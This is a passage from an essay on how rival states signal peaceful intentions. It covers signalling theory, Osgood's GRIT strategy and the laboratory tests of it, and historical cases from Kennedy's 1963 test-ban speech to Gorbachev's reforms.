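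Supporting the rival's preferred international order can also be a signal, but even a state that likes the order has a reason to let others pay for it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain kept its market open while the United States protected its industries with high tariffs. British leaders could not easily tell whether a stronger America would help maintain open trade or end it. American officials have had a similar problem with China, whose reluctance to contribute to international public goods could mean either that it opposes the existing order or that it is content to let the United States pay for them.

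A promise of restraint would be more credible if a government expected to be punished for breaking it. In the experiments Yoder cites, voters punish leaders less for breaking an assurance than for backing down from a threat, or do not punish them at all. Allies might punish them instead, since a country that breaks its word to a rival may also break its word to them. But an ally that fears the same rival may welcome the betrayal, and one with no other source of protection has no useful threat to make.

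Yoder's evidence is a survey of the signals that scholars have proposed, and governments may have others. The domestic reforms that McManus and her coauthors studied are one possible exception. A signal can also work when an honest sender loses something by sending it, as long as a greedy sender would lose more. Governments could look for signals of this kind. For example, a state might convert a tank factory to make tractors. If it stays peaceful, it can sell tractors for years and recover much of the expense, but if it means to attack, it will have to pay to convert the factory back.

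### Rising powers

A rising state has particular trouble proving that it is peaceful. While it is weak, it has to behave well whatever it wants, because its neighbors could punish it. A greedy state has even more reason to behave well, since seizing territory early might provoke the others to stop its rise, so it does better to wait until nobody can stop it. This is another of Yoder's barriers, and most earlier models of reassurance leave it out because they hold the balance of power fixed.

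In Kydd's terms, growth makes today's stakes small. Suppose a greedy state expects to be able to take five times as much in ten years as it can now. The present round is then worth only 0.2 times as much as the later one. With the payoffs used earlier, the greedy state is tempted to hide its greed whenever it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival is a security seeker it could later exploit. The rival knows this, so it learns little from ten years of good behavior.

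Not every greedy state is so patient. In models of reassurance, the greediest states often prefer to take what they want immediately, even if this reduces their future power. A rising state's restraint therefore rules out the most aggressive possibilities, but it doesn't show whether the state is peaceful or only moderately greedy. A declining rival needs to know this soon, while it still has the strength to respond.

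A rising state may break its promises once it is stronger, but the threats it makes now are a good guide to the future. If it is willing to fight over an island today, it will be at least as willing when it has more power.

As China rose, the United States could not easily tell whether Chinese cooperation was a sign of peaceful intentions. In the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the American-led order. But a China that planned to challenge it later would have behaved the same way, because cooperation kept its economy growing and did not provoke the United States into containing it. American governments hedged by continuing to trade with China while preparing for it to become more hostile. Chinese policy later moved from the slogan "hide capabilities and bide time" to "striving for achievement", and Beijing became more open about its willingness to fight over Taiwan and the South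 China Sea.

In Yoder's account, China's policy changed because Beijing had less to gain from reassurance, and more from showing resolve, once Washington had largely decided that the two countries' goals conflicted. China's leaders may also have come to want different things, perhaps partly in response to American hedging. A third possibility is that the earlier restraint could have been a pretense. The change of policy fits all three explanations, so it is not enough to establish what an earlier generation of Chinese leaders intended.

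### One act, several motives

The remaining barrier is that a signal on one issue may not reveal a state's intentions on another. In Kydd's model, a state is either a security seeker or greedy, and cooperation on trade in the first round is evidence about cooperation on security in the second. But real governments can agree on trade and disagree on borders, and they care about some issues far more than others. Outsiders may not know what a government wants on an issue or how much it cares. Yoder compares the problem to solving one equation with two unknowns.

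China may claim parts of the South China Sea because it wants natural resources, military power in the region or control over shipping, or because it wants to satisfy national feeling. The United States has little interest in the islands themselves but a great deal in the military balance and the shipping routes. China's conduct there is therefore strong evidence of how it would treat vital American interests if it wants to control the sea lanes, but weak evidence if it wants resources or to satisfy national feeling. China has reason to offer the harmless explanation whichever motive is true.

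In the 1930s, Hitler presented his demands on his neighbors as an effort to bring ethnic Germans into one state. The claim was believable for a time because it fitted his demands for Austria and the Sudetenland, where most people spoke German. It could not explain his occupation of Prague in March 1939, but by then he had acquired the Czech border fortifications and much of the country's arms industry.

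A hostile-looking act can make a state seem more hostile than it is. In the late nineteenth century, Britain and the United States quarreled several times in the Western Hemisphere over matters that were much more important to Washington than to London. As the United States grew stronger, it got its way on most of them. The two countries largely agreed on the remaining issues, so the earlier quarrels had been a poor guide to how a powerful America would treat Britain. Some people hope for the same with China once it has settled its regional disputes, but its neighbors, unlike Britain, would have to live in the region afterwards.

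Ambiguity also weakens friendly signals. Suppose that 80% of compatible states and 20% of incompatible ones would make a concession on the issue a rival cares about most, while half of each would make one on some other issue. The rival initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the state is compatible. If it knows that the concession concerns the main issue, it should raise that estimate to 80%. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that the concession concerns that issue, it should raise the estimate only to 65%.

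In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. The American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, replied that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs. Moscow was in fact coming to rely more on nuclear weapons, so a smaller army was consistent with that shift as well as with peaceful intentions.

Governments bargaining over a known conflict have less reason to hide their priorities. During the 1960s, American officials made it known that they would not fight over Czechoslovakia, which made their commitment to West Berlin more believable. A state that admits it cares less about one thing gives up some chance of getting it, which makes its claim to care about another more convincing. A greedy state trying to seem harmless gains nothing from such candor.

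### Can states know one another's intentions?

Offensive realists think problems like these cannot be overcome. The political scientist John Mearsheimer made the best-known argument for this view in 2001. He concluded that great powers should seek as much power as they can, because a state that misjudges a rival may not survive.

*Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) argues that great powers are always in the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* examines the cases optimists like best, including Germany and Russia in the Bismarck era and the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906. He argues that even these governments were not confident of each other's good intentions, because the information needed to justify such confidence is extraordinarily hard to get.

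Britain withdrew its last garrisons from Canada in 1905 and 1906, leaving a long border almost undefended against the United States, which had threatened it over Venezuela ten years earlier. It is hard to tell whether the withdrawal showed trust, because Britain had reasons to leave even if it did not trust the United States. It wanted its forces closer to home to face Germany, and it probably could not have held Canada against a determined American invasion anyway.

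Montgomery is less pessimistic than Rosato, who considers successful reassurance close to impossible. Montgomery argues that states can offer reassurance safely only under narrow conditions, so they seldom succeed.

Even if Rosato is right that states can rarely be confident of each other's intentions, it does not follow that they have to compete. The trust threshold derived earlier shows that cooperation can make sense even when a state is far from confident, unless a single betrayal would be ruinous. So the pessimists need to show both that intentions are uncertain and that betrayal would usually be ruinous.

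Worst-case reasoning also gives a government no way to tell which case is worst. Between two countries with large nuclear arsenals, an arms race that ends in an unwanted war could easily be worse than losing territory to a greedy rival. A government that considers only the danger of trusting too much ignores the risk of such a war.

Yoder and Haynes add that a rational state cannot ignore the evidence in a rival's concessions. They conclude that offensive realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may still describe how some people behave. Many of their subjects acted on overly pessimistic beliefs, while many others risked cooperating in the same circumstances. Earlier experiments by Kertzer and McGraw also suggest that worst-case thinking is a personal trait. If so, whether reassurance works depends partly on who is in office, and an honest government may have to wait until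 a more receptive one takes power on the other side.

### Hedging to learn more

A declining state can also make a rising state's behavior more informative. Yoder (2019), in *Hedging for Better Bets*, models limited containment, a policy of holding the rising state back somewhat, by measures short of war, even while it cooperates. A greedy state pretends to be peaceful because it expects a reward, and containment makes the reward smaller, so the state has less reason to pretend.

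The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Yoder's. Suppose a greedy rising state must give up gains worth 2 today to look peaceful. If it does, its rival leaves it alone, and it can build up extra power worth 5. It therefore pretends, and its restraint looks just like an honest state's. Now suppose the rival hedges from the start, so that good behavior later brings the rising state only 1.5 more than bad behavior does. That is less than the 2 it would give up by pretending, so the greedy state takes what it can now. An honest state doesn't want those gains, so it still has reason to behave well.

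Some greedy states will go on pretending. If the declining state's trust is 0.4 and, without hedging, all rising states would show restraint, seeing restraint leaves its trust at 0.4. If hedging reduces the share of greedy states that pretend to 30%, seeing restraint raises trust to about 0.69. In Yoder's model, the information is good enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war (an attack to stop the other's rise), even when power is shifting a great deal. Schram and Yoder similarly argue in *Putting Yourself Out There* that having and using the option of limited conflict can help rivals make credible assurances and avoid a larger war.

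Even when the policy works, two states with compatible goals still compete to some extent. It also requires an honest rising state to see the containment as a precaution and keep cooperating. Kim's respondents treated small hostile acts as strong evidence, and the targets of hedging may do the same. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, which American officials described as a limited measure to protect national security. In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries led by the United States of all-round containment, encirclement and suppression. A rising state that already believes this has little reason to expect a reward for good behavior, so even an honest one may stop cooperating.

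The declining state can instead withdraw from a region and see what the rising state does there. Once nothing holds the rising state back, restraint is much better evidence of what it wants. Britain's retreat from the Western Hemisphere had something of this effect, although Britain did not intend it as a test. An American withdrawal from East Asia would reveal a good deal about China's aims, but Taiwan would bear much of the risk.

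## Does it work to go first?

A government that is unsure about a rival can make a small concession and see how the rival responds. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed the best-known plan for doing this, Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension Reduction (GRIT). He published it as a book in 1962 but had been making similar arguments since *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959).

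Osgood observed that arms races escalate without negotiation, as when one side builds bombers and the other responds with its own. He thought rivals could de-escalate in the same way, by responding to each other's steps. His examples in a talk at Harvard included giving up some foreign bases, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He also suggested making the American early warning system work in both directions, to show that the United States did not intend to strike first.

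Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave ten rules, which come to roughly this procedure:

1. The government announces a general policy of reducing tension.
2. It announces a small step in advance and invites the other side to respond in some way.
3. It takes the step on schedule, whatever the other side has or hasn't promised, and makes the step easy to verify.
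4. If the other side responds, the next step is larger. If not, the government keeps taking steps of about the same size for a considerable time.
5. Throughout, it keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to meet an attack.

The invitation leaves the form of the response open because an exact request sounds like a demand backed by a threat. Osgood wanted the steps spread over different fields and regions so that they would not badly weaken the country in any one place. He also warned against mixing threats with promises, since each makes the other less believable. That advice is hard to follow while standing up to aggression. In *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*, Bunn (2023) explains that Osgood allowed a measured response to a warlike move, strong enough to show that the policy was not weakness but mild enough for the policy to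 continue.

GRIT resembles tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying whatever the other side did last. But if two governments both follow tit for tat and become hostile to each other, they will stay hostile, each waiting for the other to change. GRIT gives one of them a way to break the deadlock, at the risk of making several concessions and getting nothing in return.

GRIT is also much more cautious than unconditional disarmament. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz complained in *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in 1965, that people confused the two. Unilateral disarmers would dismantle a country's forces, or at least its nuclear weapons, whatever the enemy did, and expect the enemy to see reason. Under GRIT, a country that gets no response has given up only a few small things.

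Horowitz still doubted the plan. He thought its supporters treated the Cold War as a misunderstanding when it was partly a conflict of national interests, and that they forgot how many voters made their living from weapons. His first objection is the familiar one about greedy states. The second applies even when both states seek only security, because a government that wants to reduce tension may be unable to win public support for the necessary steps.

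### GRIT in the laboratory

Psychologists tested GRIT with a repeated prisoners' dilemma, in which the same two players meet many times. Lindskold and Collins (1978), in *Inducing Cooperation by Groups and Individuals*, had 32 groups and 32 individuals play 30 rounds each. Their opponent was supposedly a person, but its moves followed one of four programs:

- GRIT, with a general statement of intent, an announcement of specific choices and some retaliation when the subject exploited it
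- a competitive program that used its announcements to deceive
- tit for tat, without any messages
- cooperation half the time

GRIT produced more cooperation than the other programs, from both groups and individuals. In the last ten rounds, all four programs cooperated every time, and the difference disappeared toward the end. GRIT therefore seems to have started cooperation sooner without making it last longer.

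In *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT* (1983), Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais classified 87 subjects as cooperative or competitive. A simulated opponent cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then followed GRIT, tit for tat or unconditional cooperation for ten more. Both groups responded cooperatively to GRIT, but neither did to tit for tat or to unconditional cooperation, which is the closest laboratory equivalent of unconditional disarmament.

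Tit for tat was at a disadvantage in the 1978 experiment because its player could not send messages. Betz (1991), in *Response to Strategy and Communication in an Arms Race-Disarmament Dilemma*, corrected for this by testing both strategies with and without messages. He told his 80 subjects that the game was an arms race and gave them six choices instead of two. GRIT still produced more cooperation than tit for tat, and GRIT with messages produced the most. But subjects took advantage of the GRIT player more often. Messages reduced the deception, and Betz concluded that GRIT may need changes to protect whoever uses it.

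Lindskold also found that the general statement of intent did more good than the announcements of single moves. This makes sense, since an announcement covers one move, while a general statement helps the other player interpret every move, including ambiguous ones. But good will built this way is fragile. *Transforming Competitive or Cooperative Climates* (Lindskold, Betz and Walters, 1986) reports two studies with 200 subjects, in which the opponent was at first unresponsive, threatening or insulting. When it switched to carefully announced conciliation, subjects became more cooperative in every condition. In the second study, the opponent then went back to competing without announcing it, and the subjects became highly competitive again.

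In a single round of the prisoners' dilemma, every player has the preferences of a greedy state. These experiments therefore show, as a stag hunt could not, that GRIT can get cooperation even from players who would gain by cheating, as long as they expect more rounds. But the subjects had 30 rounds and very little to lose in any of them, while a cabinet deciding whether to pull back an army may not be sure of getting a second round.

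### Kennedy stops testing

On 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy gave a graduation speech about peace in Washington, *American University Commencement* (1963). He announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow and said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. "We will not be the first to resume", he added, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States had held no atmospheric tests since the previous November, so he was giving up the option to resume them rather than stopping a program in progress.

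The Soviet response was quick. The government stopped jamming Voice of America so that people could hear the speech, and both main newspapers printed it in full. On 15 June the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, welcomed the speech and said he had ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a hotline. On 25 July their negotiators initialed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Bunn writes that over the following months each side announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for warheads, and modest troop withdrawals from the front lines in Central Europe.

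The treaty did not need inspectors because an atmospheric test scatters fallout that other countries can detect. Underground tests are harder to identify because they can be mistaken for earthquakes, and the two sides never agreed on how to check for them. According to the Hoover Institution, Soviet leaders also thought the Americans and British would have a technical advantage in underground testing. The treaty therefore did not cover underground tests, and both superpowers continued them for more than 25 years. Nobody verified the cuts in spending, troops and warhead material. Khrushchev may have given up little by halting bomber production, since his armed forces were by then relying mainly on missiles.

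Osgood thought the episode showed that his strategy worked, but other explanations are at least as good. According to American University's *JFK's AU Speech* (2013), Khrushchev had written to Kennedy months before the speech that the time had come to end nuclear tests. An essay in The New York Review of Books credits the treaty to the shock of the Cuban crisis and to Khrushchev's desperate need to spend less on weapons and more on living standards. Kennedy's staff had also consulted Soviet officials informally before he spoke. His announcement probably sped up an agreement that both leaders already wanted. That is a smaller effect than Osgood claimed, but it still mattered because negotiations had failed to produce a test ban treaty since 1958.

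It is also unclear whether Kennedy was following Osgood. The nonproliferation researcher Sarah Bidgood found Osgood's book listed in Kennedy's papers, including a copy that a man in Michigan had sent him. But Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. The Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) includes both Bundy's recollection and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni's explanation of why the thaw slowed that autumn. West Germany objected, an election year was coming, and the Soviet Union had begun to offer its own initiatives, which Washington had to match or spoil the new mood. Washington also worried about losing control of the process. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) points out that matching cuts nonetheless continued under President Johnson.

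The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had paused testing before, in late 1958, without a treaty. The Soviet Union suddenly resumed in September 1961 and set off the largest bomb in history the following month. Kennedy allowed for this in his 1963 promise, which left him free to test again as soon as anyone else did.

### Nixon gives up germ weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defense. Three months later he added toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The army destroyed the weapons between 1971 and 1973. Nixon's advisers had told him that germs were slow and unreliable on a battlefield, and that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a biological attack. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from an American program how to make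 a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

Moscow announced no matching cut, but in 1971 it dropped its demand that any treaty on biological weapons also cover chemical weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A country that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

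The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its secret weapons program. From the early 1970s it built a network of supposedly civilian laboratories and factories, called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned how large the program was only when one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

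Part of the reason may be that Soviet officials never believed Nixon. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, said he and his colleagues assumed that the Americans were hiding a program. American intelligence may have encouraged this assumption. During the 1960s the FBI used a double agent to pass the Soviet military false information about American chemical weapons research, and reportedly about biological research as well.

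The case, usually told as a warning against trusting an adversary, is a good warning against a treaty without verification but less clearly one against going first. The United States gave up weapons it did not expect to use and kept its nuclear deterrent, so most of what it gained and lost did not depend on Moscow. McManus and her coauthors call this high payoff independence. The decision would have been reasonable even if Nixon had known that the Soviet Union would cheat. The damage came later, when the treaty made Western governments less watchful than they should have been. The renunciation was also weak evidence of American good will, because a greedy state would also discard a weapon it considered useless.

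### Tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after hard-liners failed to overthrow Gorbachev, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would bring home and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range, ground-launched missiles. The navy would take tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, off its surface ships and attack submarines. The air force would take its strategic bombers off alert. Bush invited the Soviet Union to do the same, and Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. In January 1992 Yeltsin, by then leader of an independent Russia, confirmed them and added more.

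Together the two sides withdrew many thousands of warheads. Bunn calls these the fastest nuclear reductions ever. By May 1992 all the tactical warheads that the Soviet Union had kept in Ukraine and the other republics were in Russia. By comparison, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate.

The speed came from leaving out everything that slows treaties, including verification. Neither country agreed to inspections of its tactical warheads or to a full exchange of numbers. The United States knows how many of its own warheads it destroyed, but it has only estimates of Russia's current arsenal, usually between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads. The State Department has said in recent years that Russia is not keeping all of its 1991 and 1992 promises. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for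 submarines, although it removed such missiles from them under its 1991 announcement.

Bush gave up little. With Germany united and the Warsaw Pact gone, American nuclear artillery in Europe no longer had a sensible target, and he cared most about getting Soviet weapons locked up. Even an aggressive Soviet leader would have wanted to bring warheads home from republics that were about to leave the union. Washington could therefore learn little about Soviet intentions from Moscow's response, but both countries were a good deal safer afterwards.

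### How often great powers reciprocate

People remember these three cases because they produced results, so the cases cannot show how often going first works. The political scientists Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman looked for a more general pattern in their 1990 book *Three-Way Street*. They used records of thousands of public actions that the United States, the Soviet Union and China took toward one another between 1948 and 1989, scored from very hostile to very friendly. They tested statistically whether one country's behavior helped predict another's.

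Goldstein and Freeman found that the three countries mostly answered friendliness with friendliness and hostility with hostility. They also found that each country strongly tended to keep doing what it had been doing. The effect of a single friendly gesture therefore fades quickly, while a longer series has more effect, which supports Osgood's rule about continuing without an immediate response. However, their data recorded only public acts. A secret germ program would not appear in them, and a friendly speech might score as very friendly without changing anything important.

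Most other evidence from before the end of the Cold War supports this. Patchen (1987), in *Strategies for Eliciting Cooperation from an Adversary*, reviewed experiments and studies of relations between states. He concluded that the best general policy is to reciprocate, and to use unilateral initiatives when both sides are stuck in competition. On this view, a government would use GRIT to break a deadlock and then return to tit for tat.

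More recent survey experiments asked people in the United States and China about ways to wind down the two countries' tariff war. When the other side cut tariffs first, 67% to 72% of Americans and 77% to 84% of Chinese supported a response by their own government, depending on how it responded. But approval fell sharply when their own country had made the first cut and the other side gave back less than it had received. A leader who follows Osgood and keeps making concessions without an adequate response may therefore run out of support at home before the rival is convinced.

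A rival may also ignore the first step. In 2022 the Biden administration promised not to conduct tests that destroy a satellite with a missile fired from the ground and leave debris in orbit. Dozens of countries made the same promise, but by mid-2023 neither Russia nor China had done so.

### Small steps and signaling theory

GRIT seems to conflict with the models of costly signals described earlier. Osgood wanted the first steps to be small enough to be safe, but a greedy state can easily imitate a small step. In Kydd's model with the payoffs used above, a first step worth a twentieth of the main settlement proves good intentions only if trust is below 2.5%. If trust is higher, some greedy states would gain by taking the same step.

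But two security seekers may already think each other probably peaceful and still defect, because each expects the other to defect out of caution. Going first can solve this problem. In the stag hunt described earlier, both states choose at the same time. If one state instead cooperates openly and cannot take the step back before the other responds, the other no longer has to guess what the first will do. A security seeker in that position gets 1 by cooperating and 2/3 by exploiting, so it cooperates.

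The first state must guess what kind of rival it faces. If it cooperates, it gets 1 from a security seeker and 0 from a greedy state, which averages to *t*, the probability that the rival is a security seeker. If it defects, the other side defects too and it gets 1/3. Cooperating first is therefore worthwhile when *t* is at least 1/3, whereas cooperating when both states choose at the same time requires a *t* of at least 1/2.

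A greedy state can make the same calculation. It gets 2/3 if a security seeker reciprocates its cooperation, so it expects 2*t*/3 from going first and 1/3 from defecting. It will go first when *t* is at least 1/2, because it cannot exploit a rival that waits to see its move.

| Trust in the other side | Both states choose at once | One state goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Everyone defects | Nobody takes the first step |
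| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Everyone defects | Only a security seeker takes it |
| Above 1/2 | Security seekers cooperate if each expects the other to | Even a greedy state may take it |

In the bottom row, the first step proves nothing about the state that takes it, but it leads to cooperation if the other state is a security seeker. This is a fair description of 1963 and 1991. Both governments had reasons to want the outcome, each had some idea that the other wanted it too, and one of them had to go first. If trust is lower, a small step will not be enough, and the government needs one of the costlier signals discussed earlier.

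Osgood's rules fit this explanation quite well. Announcing a step and then taking it on schedule, without waiting for a promise, makes it a real first move instead of an offer. His advice to keep steps reversible fits less well, because if the first state can easily undo its step after the second has cooperated, the second must again guess what the first will do. A good first step is therefore hard to reverse until the second state has had time to respond, but small enough that the first state can recover if no response comes.

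The general statement of intent can help too, even though it commits the state to nothing. In Baliga and Sjöström's *Arms Races and Negotiations*, each of two states would prefer to avoid an arms race but sees a small chance that the other will arm no matter what. Each also fears that the other will arm out of fear, and without communication an arms race is inevitable. If the two can talk first, and states that always arm are rare enough, there is an equilibrium in which the chance of an arms race is close to zero. Acharya and Ramsay found that communication made no difference in their model, but only one country could speak in it. It is therefore important to GRIT that the rival replies from the beginning, even if only with a speech.

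### When going first invites exploitation

The minimum trust a state needs to go first depends on how much it would lose if betrayed. If *l* again stands for the loss from cooperating with a defector, a state should go first only when *t* is at least *l* / (1 + *l*). The minimum is one third when *l* is 1/2, and about 0.82 when the loss is nine times as large. Osgood tried to keep the steps small so that a state would never lose more from a betrayal than it had given up in the step itself. Withdrawing a brigade risks only the security that brigade provided, whereas an invasion might follow if the state withdrew an army.

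Another drawback of a large, sudden concession, Osgood warned, is that an opponent might take it as a lack of confidence and become more aggressive, as the deterrence model predicts of a greedy state. In 1963 Kennedy had just made Khrushchev take his missiles out of Cuba, so few people in Moscow can have thought that the speech came from weakness. The same speech would be much riskier for a government that had recently lost a confrontation.

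Hidden cheating is a more serious problem because the procedure depends on seeing what the other side does. Under GRIT, a country takes larger steps only after the other side responds, but it can mistake cheating for cooperation. In the 1970s, Western governments thought the Soviet Union had given up biological weapons when it was building more. Where cheating is easy to hide, the country that goes first can safely give up only what it would be willing to lose even if it got nothing in return.

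The most patient exploiter reciprocates until the steps become valuable, then cheats. Bidgood cites the international relations scholar Nicholas Wheeler, who points out that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival will remain trustworthy as the stakes and the temptation grow. Suppose there are four steps, worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 times the payoffs used above. A greedy state that cheats on the first step gets 1 from it and, after mutual defection on the other three, a total of about 5.7. If it reciprocates three times and cheats on the last step, it gets about 12.7. Its good behavior on the first three steps is therefore no evidence that it will behave well on the fourth.

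The initiator in this example still does better than it would have without GRIT. It gets 7 from the first three steps and nothing from the last, compared with a total of 5 if both sides had defected throughout. But this holds only if the last betrayal does no more harm than a payoff of zero represents. A government needs verification or some other protection before taking a step at which it could not survive betrayal, however many smaller steps its rival has matched.

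## What made the West believe Gorbachev?

When Mikhail Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Communist Party in March 1985, few American officials saw any reason to trust him. Soviet troops had been fighting in Afghanistan for more than five years, and many people in the Reagan administration thought Moscow had violated every arms agreement it had ever signed. The secretary of state, George Shultz, wanted to negotiate anyway, and he clashed over this with the secretary of defense, Caspar Weinberger, according to the State Department's official history. By the end of 1991, hardly any Western government still feared a Soviet attack. Between those dates, Gorbachev had taken a long series of conciliatory steps, some of which required Moscow to give up very little and others a great deal.

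### A test ban and reforms at home

In July 1985 Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons on 6 August, and he invited the United States to join. He extended the moratorium several times, until February 1987. Soviet weapons designers lost a year and a half of testing while the Americans carried out more than twenty tests, but Moscow could resume testing at any time, and eventually did. The Reagan administration called the moratorium propaganda, said that the Soviet Union had just finished a busy round of tests, and argued that nobody could verify a ban. Gorbachev partly answered the last objection in 1986 by letting a private group of American scientists set up seismometers in the region around the main Soviet test site. He had followed Osgood's rules for unilateral initiatives fairly closely, but Washington did not reciprocate.

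His next important step was to end the exile of Andrei Sakharov, a physicist who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights. The authorities had banished Sakharov to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, in January 1980 after he criticized the invasion of Afghanistan. In December 1986 Gorbachev telephoned to tell him he could return to Moscow. This gave the party's best-known critic a platform in the capital, and Sakharov immediately used it to demand the release of other prisoners. Shultz later wrote that the decision made an impression on some of Gorbachev's severest skeptics.

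The government also began to let people leave. The number of exit visas for Soviet Jews rose from about 1,000 in 1986 to tens of thousands a year by the end of the decade, a change the CIA called remarkable. As a result, the Soviet Union lost many educated workers, and the party lost some of its hold over those who stayed. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, invited Shultz to give him a list of people who wanted to emigrate. Jack Matlock, who became the American ambassador in 1987, thought Shevardnadze's efforts to change the Soviet system did more than anything else to persuade Shultz that the two men had compatible goals.

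Glasnost, or openness, went further. Newspapers began to print criticism, and cinemas showed *Repentance*, a film that attacked Stalin's rule. Under perestroika, or restructuring, new laws allowed small private businesses and cooperatives. Gorbachev wanted less corruption and a more efficient economy, and any such gains would not depend on what the West did. The reforms endangered the party's power at home, and by 1991 they had helped to end both Communist rule and the Soviet Union.

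Officials in Washington were debating by April 1986 whether the Soviet Union was really changing, and by late 1987 Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was treating glasnost and perestroika as a hopeful sign for arms control. Others thought the openness was mostly for show. William Scott, a former American air attaché in Moscow, made this argument in the Air & Space Forces Association's *Another Look at the USSR’s “Defensive” Doctrine* (1988). Glasnost had not reached military affairs, the subject that worried Western soldiers most. Scott pointed out that foreigners could no longer subscribe to two major Soviet military journals and that the rules on where they could travel had barely changed since the late 1950s.

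### The INF Treaty and Afghanistan

On 8 December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. For the first time, American inspectors visited Soviet missile bases, and some lived for years outside a missile factory in Votkinsk. Earlier Soviet governments had treated such inspections as spying.

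Gorbachev had made most of the concessions. He stopped insisting that British and French missiles count toward the Western total, gave up the missiles he had wanted to keep in Asia, and agreed to include the SS-23, a missile his generals said had too short a range for the treaty to cover. In February 1987 he also stopped making an agreement conditional on limits to Reagan's missile defense program.

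The military sacrifice was smaller than these concessions suggest. Soviet long-range missiles could still hit any target in Western Europe, and the treaty removed American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. The banned weapons carried only about 4% of the two countries' nuclear warheads. Some Western critics thought that even an aggressive Soviet Union would welcome the treaty, because it left NATO with fewer nuclear weapons in Europe to offset the Soviet advantage in tanks. The treaty also did not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) reported that Russian military leaders wanted to leave it so that they could aim such missiles at neighbors like China, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating.

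In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5. A few days later, a reporter in Moscow asked Reagan about calling the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983. Reagan replied that he had been talking about "another time, another era" (National Security Archive, 2008).

Soviet troops were already leaving Afghanistan by then. Gorbachev had agreed in April 1988 to pull them out, and the last of them crossed the border on 15 February 1989. He gave up some prestige and left an allied government to fight largely on its own, though he kept sending it weapons. But he also got the Soviet Union out of a war that had killed about 15,000 of its soldiers. A greedy state would also leave a war it was failing to win, so the withdrawal was weaker evidence of good intentions than it looked. Western governments had demanded it since 1980 and welcomed it, but some officials remained wary. In a transcript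 published by the National Security Archive (2018), a senior State Department official expresses deep suspicion of Soviet aims while talking to Pakistan's ambassador.

### How new ideas about defense reached Moscow

None of these steps had affected what NATO feared most, the Soviet army in Europe. Two Western ideas for making that army less threatening had been circulating in Moscow for several years.

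Georgi Arbatov probably helped to bring the idea of common security to Gorbachev. He had sat on the Palme Commission, directed the main Soviet institute for the study of the United States and advised Gorbachev. In February 1986 Gorbachev told a party congress that security between the two superpowers could only be mutual, which is close to the commission's central claim. The similar wording can't prove Arbatov's influence, however, and other advisers held similar views.

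The path of non-offensive defense to Gorbachev is better documented, because one of the people involved has described it. In *Confining the military to defense as a route to disarmament*, the American physicist Frank von Hippel recalls visiting the Soviet Union in 1983 to discuss the arms race with a group of scientists led by Yevgeny Velikhov. When Gorbachev took power fifteen months later, von Hippel learned that these scientists were advising the new leader. In June 1986 von Hippel heard Boserup, Neild and von Müller explain their ideas in Budapest at a meeting of Pugwash, an international network of scientists who work on disarmament. He invited them to speak at a forum in Moscow the following February. Andrei Kokoshin, a member of Velikhov's group, already favored non-offensive defense and urged von Hippel to include it in his report to Gorbachev on the forum. The four Westerners sent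 Gorbachev their letter in October 1987, and he replied a month later.

The letter came too late to have started the policy. The Warsaw Pact had already declared its doctrine defensive in May 1987, when it also proposed cutting forces in Europe until neither side could launch a surprise attack or a general offensive. The earlier meetings may have influenced this declaration. The exchange of letters mainly shows that Gorbachev liked the idea and wanted Western researchers to know it.

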